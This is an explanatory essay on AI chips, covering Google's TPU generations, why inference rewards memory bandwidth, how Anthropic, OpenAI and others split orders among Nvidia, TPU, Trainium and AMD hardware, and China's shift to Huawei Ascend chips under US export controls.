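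Compilers, which translate a program into a chip's instructions, mattered more than the ability to run old compiled programs. Each instruction on the second TPU is 322 bits long and controls several parts of the chip in the same cycle, so the compiler has to plan their work in advance. Intel's Itanium processor used a similar approach, and Jouppi and Yoon's team think compiler problems probably caused its failure. When Google adds units to a TPU, it lengthens the instructions and recompiles the models. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) therefore call compatibility with old compiled programs superfluous in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

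CPU makers do not have this freedom, because their customers own huge amounts of finished software. The six applications of 2017 each had only 100 to 1,500 lines of neural-network code, and the rest, up to millions of lines, stayed on the CPU. Planning everything in advance has a disadvantage when requests vary in length, as they do for a language model. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* explains that the system must then compile again or fill short requests with useless data.

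Google also found that its neural networks grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If a chip takes two years to design and is used for three, the networks grow nearly eightfold in that time. The types of network Google used also shifted between 2016 and 2026, with LSTMs and similar networks falling from 29% of the work to less than 0.5%, and Transformers, the type behind current language models, rising from zero to 74%.

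The TPU's basic layout has stayed the same since the second generation, although sceptics had expected such changes to make the chip obsolete. The layout still works because Transformers also consist mainly of matrix multiplications, and because Google had added a more flexible unit for other calculations. Google also added SparseCores, small processors that look up entries in the huge tables behind its advertising and recommendation models. They take up about 5% of the chip, and TechInsights reports in *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details* that they make these models run five to seven times as fast. A company that sold chips to everyone would have had less reason to include them.

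### From one chip to 9,216

Since the second generation, Google has connected its training TPUs into large groups called pods. The figures below are from Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 review.

| | Year | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 |
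| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 |

The peak speed of a pod reportedly rose 3,600-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, but that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on TPU v2 with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood. At 16 bits the increase is 1,800-fold, of which 50-fold comes from faster chips and 36-fold from using more of them. Memory bandwidth per chip grew only about tenfold, so it has fallen behind arithmetic speed on TPUs, as it has on Nvidia's GPUs.

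Using thousands of chips together creates a reliability problem similar to that of vacuum tubes. Since TPU v4, Google has connected blocks of 64 chips through switches that redirect light with tiny mirrors. If a block fails, the switches can connect a spare in its place. An Ironwood pod has 144 blocks, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks.

### Separate chips for training and inference

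The first TPU did only inference, and the next two generations did both training and inference. For the fourth generation, Google made separate training and inference chips from the same parts. According to slides by Jouppi and Swing (2023), the training chip had two cores of the type used in the inference chip and twice as much high-bandwidth memory. Google gave the inference chip only one core so that air could cool it, which made it easier to install in data centres around the world, close to users.

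In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* calls this the first split in the product line, although the fourth generation was also split. Specifications in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* show that the new versions differ from each other in a new way.

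| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity, gigabytes | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory, megabytes | 128 | 384 |

In the fourth generation, the inference chip was a smaller version of the training chip. The eighth-generation inference chip, the 8i, has more memory than the 8t training chip but less arithmetic capacity, and it can read about 64% more data per operation at peak speed. The two chips also have different networks and specialized units.

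Language models are the main reason for this change. A model can process all the words of a prompt together, and the speed of this step depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. But the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the weights again, along with stored results for all the earlier tokens (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). For Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, the stored results for a text of 128,000 tokens take up 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of weights.

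Training and inference still overlap. The 8i is also meant for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Google has since added the 8i Max, which has twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of the 8i. It has also added the 8tx, which is meant for confidential inference but also suits small training jobs. In late 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". The newest TPU on general sale was Ironwood, which Google sells for both training and inference.

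## How AI companies choose chips in 2025 and 2026

Google now sells TPUs to competitors, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, and has ordered GPUs from AMD. By 2026 most of the largest AI companies used several kinds of chip, so they had to decide how many of each to buy.

### Who uses which chips

Anthropic published a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026, and it describes the company's contracts in unusual detail. The table below groups them by chip, using the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

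| Chip | Suppliers | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, Google and others | $401–426 billion | Mostly no; not stated for deliveries in 2028–2031 |
| Nvidia GPU | SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | about $251 billion | SpaceX: yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027; others: only in limited cases |
| Trainium and other Amazon chips | Amazon | at least $110 billion | No, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
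| AMD GPU | AMD | over $20 billion | No, unless AMD breaks the contract |

TPUs account for slightly more than half of the total and Nvidia's GPUs for just under a third. These proportions are rough because the amounts mix guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates. They also describe future spending, and Anthropic does not publish the mix of chips it runs today. Other published totals range from $518 billion to $895 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that such figures are not interchangeable, since they come from different documents and count different obligations.

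In an announcement about its TPU order, Anthropic (2026) wrote that using many kinds of chips lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also gave lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier as reasons in its prospectus. Dependence is a risk because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products and could keep scarce chips for themselves.

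Money also influenced the choice. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon promotes Trainium2 as a cheaper chip and claims 30–40% more performance for the price than comparable GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* judged that Trainium2 lagged behind Nvidia's systems in many ways, and its memory bandwidth of 2.9 terabytes a second is about a third of that of Nvidia's B200.

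OpenAI has made agreements for even more kinds of hardware. The Turkish technology site Tamindir's *OpenAI rakibinin Kapısını Çaldı* (2026) lists a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts, a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and one for 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom. Companies often measure large orders by the electricity the hardware will use. The Nvidia letter does not commit OpenAI to buy anything. OpenAI unveiled the first custom chip, Jalapeno, in June 2026 and planned to start using it by the end of the year. In January 2026, OpenAI ordered 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, whose chips each fill a whole silicon wafer, for more than $10 billion. It wanted these chips mainly for answering quickly, and they make up less than 3% of the capacity in the four agreements.

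xAI, the maker of Grok, has relied on Nvidia. Its first large data centre, Colossus 1, has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and its parent company SpaceX now rents all of them to Anthropic. Microsoft also rents Nvidia GPUs to other companies, but in late 2025 it announced that it would rely more on its own chips, which Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance. Meta buys GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. It also designs a chip called MTIA, which it has used mainly in the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

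Nvidia has roughly 80% of the market for AI chips in data centres, but its share is falling, according to *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, from the newsletter Quantum Frontier. It gives yearly growth rates of 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs. At those rates, a GPU share of 80% would fall to 76% after one year and 57% after five. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia alone will keep 70–75% until the end of the decade, which is possible only if custom chips soon grow more slowly.

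### Why inference opened the market

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to share their results after every step. Running a finished model, called inference, can take only a few chips, and the code changes less often. A company can therefore try a new chip for inference without moving its other work. Inference has also grown. Quantum Frontier quotes estimates by the consulting firm Deloitte that it made up a third of AI computing in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026.

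Inference also needs different strengths from a chip. Because an ordinary language model reads all its weights again for each token, memory bandwidth limits the speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. To generate a single response, a chip must read all of that from memory for each token. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most 4,800 / 140, or about 34, tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help, because each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition per token. At 34 tokens a second, that adds up to less than 5 trillion operations a second, about half a percent of the H200's peak speed.

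Several techniques raise this limit. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles it, and some models use only part of their weights for each token. A small model can also predict several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Splitting a model across several chips combines their bandwidth, but the chips lose time exchanging data.

GPU owners reduce the waste mainly by serving many people at once. If two H200s share the 70-billion-parameter model perfectly and serve a single user with 4,000 tokens of text, they have to read the weights plus 1.3 gigabytes of stored results for each token, and can write about 68 tokens a second. With 32 such users, they read the weights once for everyone and 1.3 gigabytes for each person. Each user gets about 53 tokens a second, and the total is about 1,700, which is 25 times the single-user rate. So GPUs can produce tokens cheaply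 in large batches, but they cannot make any one user's answer very fast. Long texts reduce the benefit of batching. At 128,000 tokens, each user's stored results take 42.9 gigabytes, so the two H200s have room for only three users.

Competing with Nvidia became easier because a rival could win customers by offering more memory instead of faster arithmetic. AMD's MI300X had 192 gigabytes, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model on one chip, while Nvidia's H100 had 80. Nvidia also improved its memory. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster.

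Inference only partly explains how companies choose chips. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and running Claude internally. Anthropic also trains Claude on TPUs and Trainium, so these chips compete with Nvidia's for training too.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip makers, get around the bandwidth limit by storing the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. A Groq chip reads its SRAM at 80 terabytes a second, nearly 17 times as fast as an H200 reads its HBM. But each chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 chips in nine racks. Together they hold 132 gigabytes, so Groq must store at least some of the weights in fewer than 16 bits each. Patel and Singh report that this system gives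 each user about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times as many as an H100.

A Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on four of these chips. An announcement listed in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* claims 969 tokens a second for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. By the same formula, eight H200s could generate at most about 47 tokens a second at 16 bits per parameter.

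Both designs give up memory capacity. One user with 128,000 tokens of text adds 42.9 gigabytes of stored results, which would fill 187 more Groq chips or almost a whole Cerebras wafer. SRAM also takes up a lot of silicon, and a Groq system needs about nine times the chip area of an H100 for the same peak arithmetic speed. Cerebras must also make a working chip out of an entire wafer, which raises its costs. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that a Cerebras chip stops making sense once the model and the stored results no longer fit in its memory. Its links to other chips are also too weak to make it attractive for training.

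The speed is worth paying for when a person is waiting, as in a spoken conversation. Stratechery expects speed to matter less for AI agents that work overnight without supervision, which could use slower and cheaper memory. Qualcomm has made a similar bet with its AI200, an inference card with 768 gigabytes of the type of memory used in phones.

In December 2025, Nvidia responded to Groq by buying a non-exclusive licence to its technology for a reported $20 billion, and Groq's founder and main engineers joined Nvidia. Quantum Frontier calls this an acquisition, but Patel and Singh describe only a licence and the move of staff. Nvidia now combines its Rubin GPUs, which keep the long stored results in HBM, with Groq's chips, which do the steps that benefit most from SRAM. Because the deal also took a competitor's core engineering team, the price does not show how much Nvidia valued the technology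 alone. Still, Nvidia is unlikely to have built the combined system if its GPUs alone were the best choice for fast answers.

### A test of eight accelerators

Most speed claims for AI chips come from the companies that sell them. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently compared eight accelerators. They ran Llama models, measuring time per token and power, and also timed single operations such as matrix multiplication. They had direct access to most of the hardware, including one Cerebras system and a rack of 72 Groq chips. Because that rack supported few models, they timed Llama 3.1 8B through Groq's online service. They also timed SambaNova's SN-40 through an online service, and measured power on the older SN-30.

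| Accelerator | Memory for the weights, gigabytes | Bandwidth, terabytes a second | Idle power, share of rated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 | 1.9 | 20% |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 20% |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | 5.3 | 20% |
| Google TPU v5e | 16 | 0.8 | not measured |
| Intel Gaudi (first generation) | 32 | 1.0 | 30% |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 64 | 2.0 | 40% (SN-30) |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 80% |
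| Groq | 0.23 | 80 | not given |

With Llama 3.1 8B and few requests at a time, Cerebras needed 23% of the H100's time per token, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. Cerebras was therefore about 4.4 times as fast as the H100, although its memory bandwidth is 6,000 times as high. With memory that fast, other delays must take up most of the time.

For larger jobs, the researchers had to calculate the results from a model of each system. With Llama 3.1 70B and 128,000 tokens of text, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches. For larger batches, SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU did better. Groq was among the best at generating tokens only if communication between its chips took no time.

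Some of the special-purpose chips also waste a lot of power when idle. A Cerebras system has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. Such a system suits a company with steady demand, but not a laboratory that runs occasional experiments.

Software caused the researchers the most trouble. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for neural networks, has over 3,000 operations, while Groq and SambaNova each supported only a few hundred. Preparing a model for Groq could take 75 minutes, and some builds took up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

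The test is more useful for comparing designs than for deciding what to buy in 2026. The A100 dates from 2020, and Intel and Google have released newer chips than the ones tested. Golden and colleagues also compare speed and energy but not prices. Their most striking result is that Cerebras moves a byte with 34,454 times less energy than the H100, but this compares data moving within one chip with data moving between two. Their formula for this figure also divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time. This may only be a misprint, but the figure needs checking.

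### How strong CUDA's hold is

Nvidia's software can make its chips faster in practice than AMD chips with higher advertised speeds. AMD advertised the MI300X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 990 trillion for Nvidia's H100. In an independent test cited by Patel and Singh, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion and was slower than the H100 because AMD's software was less mature.

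The MI300X still offered more arithmetic per dollar on paper. At the midpoints of the price ranges Patel and Singh give, it cost $17,500 and an H100 cost $27,500. To match its arithmetic per dollar, the H100 would have had to reach 974 trillion operations a second, or 98% of its peak. According to Quantum Frontier, even 70% is a very good result. So people who bought H100s were paying for something else, such as software that worked immediately, better connections between chips or lower engineering costs.

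Nvidia's hold on developers has weakened. Many write in PyTorch and never touch CUDA directly, so they can change chips if the new chip's maker has built the software to run PyTorch on it. Triton, a language for writing fast GPU programs, makes code less dependent on Nvidia, and language models can now translate some CUDA programs for other chips. Golden and colleagues expect language models to write optimised code for new accelerators much faster than people can.

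Switching to other AI chips is still hard for most companies. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, thinks that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to do it, and that moving training is harder than moving inference. Anthropic needed years to build the software that distributes its work among different chips.

### When switching pays

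The price of a chip is only part of what it costs to use. Total cost of ownership also includes electricity, cooling, networking, buildings and staff. Dividing this total by the work the chip really does gives the cost per unit of work. Changing chips pays if

(old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × volume > switching cost

The following figures are invented to show how the rule works.

| Invented example | Old chip | New chip |
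|---|---|---|
| Total cost per hour | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Tokens per hour | 4 million | 3.75 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.40 |

The new chip saves 10 cents per million tokens. If switching costs $30 million, the company has to produce 300 trillion tokens to break even. An old chip running continuously produces about 35 billion tokens a year, so roughly 2,900 of them would take three years to produce that many. Over those three years, a company with 100,000 chips would save over $1 billion, but one with 500 would save only $5 million and should keep its old chips.

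The result depends heavily on software. If poor software limits the new chip to 3 million tokens an hour, its cost per million tokens rises to 50 cents and it saves no money at any volume. Real differences can be larger. Quantum Frontier describes tests of 3,500 GPUs at 11 cloud companies, in which tokens per dollar varied by a factor of nearly 1.8 for the same model of GPU. Some buyers could therefore save more by switching cloud companies than by switching chips.

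A large company can also benefit from being able to switch, even if it never does. Suppose the company in the example rents 100,000 old chips for three years, for a total of $5.3 billion. If the owner of the chips lowers the rent by 5% to keep the customer, the company saves about $260 million, almost nine times the switching cost. Moorhead thinks this kind of bargaining is the main danger to Nvidia, because it could lower Nvidia's prices even if few customers leave.

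### How much shortages mattered

AI companies have complained about shortages since 2023, first of GPUs and then of high-bandwidth memory. In 2022 the cloud company CoreWeave was advertising H100s for the following year from $2.23 an hour. By 2023, according to a headline in Gwern's directory, start-ups were competing for GPUs "like Toilet Paper during the Pandemic". The memory shortage followed in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Micron, one of the few makers of high-bandwidth memory, decided in 2025 to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to concentrate on AI.

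By 2026 electricity and construction had become major obstacles too. Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, described in September "a huge shortage of the power and labor needed" for AI. Anthropic originally wanted larger sites but began to consider ones with 200 megawatts, and later some with as little as 50. One of its builders in New York State had to compete with a football stadium for electricians.

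A shortage changes the switching rule, because a company that cannot get more of the old chip has to compare the new chip with having no chip at all. Suppose the company in the invented example sells a million tokens for $1.00, and the new chip costs 60 cents per million tokens instead of 40. The new chip is now more expensive than the old one, which costs 50 cents, but it still earns 40 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the company recovers its $30 million after 75 trillion tokens, a quarter of the previous figure.

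OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs may be a case of this. In June 2025 the company said it was only testing TPUs and had no plans to use them widely. In October 2026 news organisations reported that it intended to buy them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to add computing power quickly. A Reuters story, *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026), says companies in general are increasingly interested in TPUs because they are looking for cheaper chips. OpenAI has not commented, so its reason is unknown.

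Shortages do not always push buyers away from Nvidia. A shortage of HBM also limits the supply of TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs. When electricity is scarce, companies use data centres that are already running, and these often contain Nvidia GPUs. This scarcity led Anthropic to spend more on Nvidia hardware. It rented Colossus 1 because it could have the chips within a month, and it turned to newer cloud companies such as Lambda, which supplies Nvidia GPUs, because they could provide power sooner than Amazon or Microsoft.

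A limited supply of electricity also makes efficiency more valuable. A company that can get only 100 megawatts earns more from a chip that produces more tokens per joule, even if the chip is expensive. Some of the hardware shortage may come from waste. Quantum Frontier cites accounts from people with whole racks of idle GPUs, perhaps one generation old, while other companies complained that they could not get enough.

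Anthropic was short of computing power. It limited free use of its products, raised some prices, and paid more for chips it rented at short notice. This shortage explains why it bought so many chips of different kinds at once, but its long TPU contracts are better explained by lower costs and independence from a single supplier. Anthropic was already using Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2023, and its TPU contracts run well beyond 2027. It probably would not have ordered TPUs for delivery in 2031 if it only needed a temporary substitute for Nvidia. Smaller companies did not make the same move because of the software involved.

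A surplus of Nvidia GPUs would be a better test, since buyers who left only because of the shortage should then return. Anthropic could not return quickly. About 80% of the commitments in an earlier version of its prospectus were non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the hardware, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

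## China's move to domestic chips under export controls

American AI companies that order TPUs or Trainium can still buy Nvidia's GPUs. Chinese companies lost that option in October 2022, when the United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Their demand for computing kept growing, so China is the clearest case of a law stopping buyers from getting the chip they prefer. The case is complicated by the Chinese government, which since 2025 has discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that the United States allows.

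### How Nvidia adapted to the rules

The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia got round it by slowing the links. Its A800 and H800 did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which was a handicap mainly for training on many chips at once. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link test and limited arithmetic alone, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

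TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

The H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400. Memory bandwidth did not count towards the score, so Nvidia gave the H20 memory that reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 was weak at training, but it could generate an answer for a single user faster than the banned H100.

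*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes the A800, H800 and H20 as "detuned" versions of Nvidia's standard chips.

| Nvidia chip | Difference from the standard chip | When the US allowed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | slower links than the A100 | late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | slower links than the H100 | 2023 to October 2023 |
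| H20 | about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but faster memory | 2024 to April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | none | from January 2026, by individual licence |

Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge when the US began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The US relented in July, but China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that month over alleged back doors in the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese state media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the Chinese government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators.

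The H200 had a similar history. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow its sale to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Within days, ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large orders, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). The formal rule followed in January. Its conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

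In March, Nvidia's chief executive said that the American and Chinese governments had both cleared H200 shipments. In May none had arrived, although ten Chinese firms had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The firms had held back after guidance from Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in the summer. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

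Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. At $27,500 each, a typical price for the older H100, that would be only about 87,000 chips. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and if it is right, most of those chips were either sold in other quarters or still unsold.

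### Huawei's Ascend chips

The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, which also makes phones and telecom equipment. TSMC manufactured the original 2019 Ascend 910 until American restrictions ended Huawei's access to TSMC. Reuther and colleagues report that the later 910B and 910C keep the same core design but come from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Huawei also obtained some chips from abroad through intermediaries.

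SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes the process used to make the newest Ascend chip, the 950PR, as comparable to 7 nanometres. TSMC had that technology in 2018.

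Huawei claims that the 950PR is about 2.8 times as fast as the H20 at 4-bit arithmetic, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026). The comparison favors the 950PR because the H20 has no 4-bit circuits. The 950PR also uses 1.5 times as much power, and its memory is much slower. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each. By the bandwidth formula, an H20 with 4,000 gigabytes a second could write at most about 114 tokens a second for one user (4,000 / 35), and a 950PR card with 1,400 gigabytes a second could write at most 40. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, which need less bandwidth. The 950DT, which has faster memory, is for training and for writing answers.

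The table's figures come from CNews, the Russian site iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) and Nvidia's specifications. The Ascend 960 figures are Huawei's planned specifications.

| Chip | Memory, gigabytes | Bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 (planned for early 2027) | 288 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 4.0 |
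| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8.0 |

If Huawei meets its plans, the 960 will have faster memory than Nvidia's B300 of 2025, but Huawei is far behind in computing speed. According to June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the 950PR ranks below the H100 of 2022. The testimony argues for export controls, but Huawei's own choice to compare its 2026 chip with the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, also suggests that Huawei is behind.

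Ascend users also have to switch from CUDA to Huawei's platform, CANN. The switch has become easier for running popular models. The open-source project vLLM Ascend adapts a widely used inference program to Huawei's chips. It lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Training code is still harder to move, as with other alternatives to Nvidia.

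### Why Huawei cannot make enough

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. The Hudson testimony cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that Huawei's output that year would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, while American production would equal 6.89 million. The estimate for Huawei is consistent with its target, since 750,000 Ascends would equal 94,000 to 150,000 B300s if one B300 equals five to eight Ascends.

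Output is low partly because yield, the share of chips that work, is low. A 2024 headline in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* put the yield of Huawei's AI chip at 20%. SMIC's yields are still well below TSMC's, and a larger chip like the 950PR is more likely to contain a defect.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the tighter limit. The US restricted its export to China in December 2024. Huawei says its 950 series uses HBM of its own design, but it has not named the manufacturer, and no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). The memory maker CXMT plans to start, but only 20–30% of its HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix in South Korea (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters). The research organisation Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing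 power as Nvidia in 2026. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimates that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. Together they do about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips and roughly four times as much electricity. In *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, the consultancy Creative Strategies thinks China will accept the extra power use to gain control over its supply. But this approach uses up Huawei's limited supply of chips faster.

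According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

### What DeepSeek trained on Ascend

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for R1, a strong model that it had trained cheaply on Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware writes that DeepSeek then failed repeatedly to train the successor, R2, on Ascend chips, returned to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. This account comes from an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that relied on unnamed sources. An earlier headline in Gwern's directory attributes R2's delay to Liang's dissatisfaction with its progress, and both accounts may be true.

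The failure is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if it happened, it would not mean that Ascend chips couldn't train a large model. In a 2025 paper, Huawei researchers described training their own large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on Ascend. Huawei makes the chips and software, so we can't infer from their success how difficult it would have been for anyone else. The Chinese company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend.

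DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the best evidence that Chinese companies can serve a leading model on domestic chips. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access so that it could adapt its systems. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release, and Chinese companies then ordered so many Huawei 950PRs that the price reportedly rose by about 20%. Anyone with the hardware can run the published model to check that it works.

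The claims about training are weaker. Huawei said that its chips did some of V4's training but did not say how much, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained V4 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei led the team, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a finished model and usually takes far less computing than creating one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the same claim and added that Chinese chips were working well for inference but still had problems with training.

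DeepSeek may try again with its next model, V5. In November, the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported that the company planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, citing unnamed people in the industry (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) specifies the 950 series.

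### How Chinese companies kept using Nvidia

In 2024, two years into the ban, Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to a headline in Gwern's directory. The ban had not yet made them scarce because companies had bought A800s and H800s while they could, and smugglers supplied banned chips. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

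Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Customs data also suggest a large trade, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

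Some buyers made little effort to hide which chips they wanted. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a state research institute's contract for four A100s and a university's request for two A800s.

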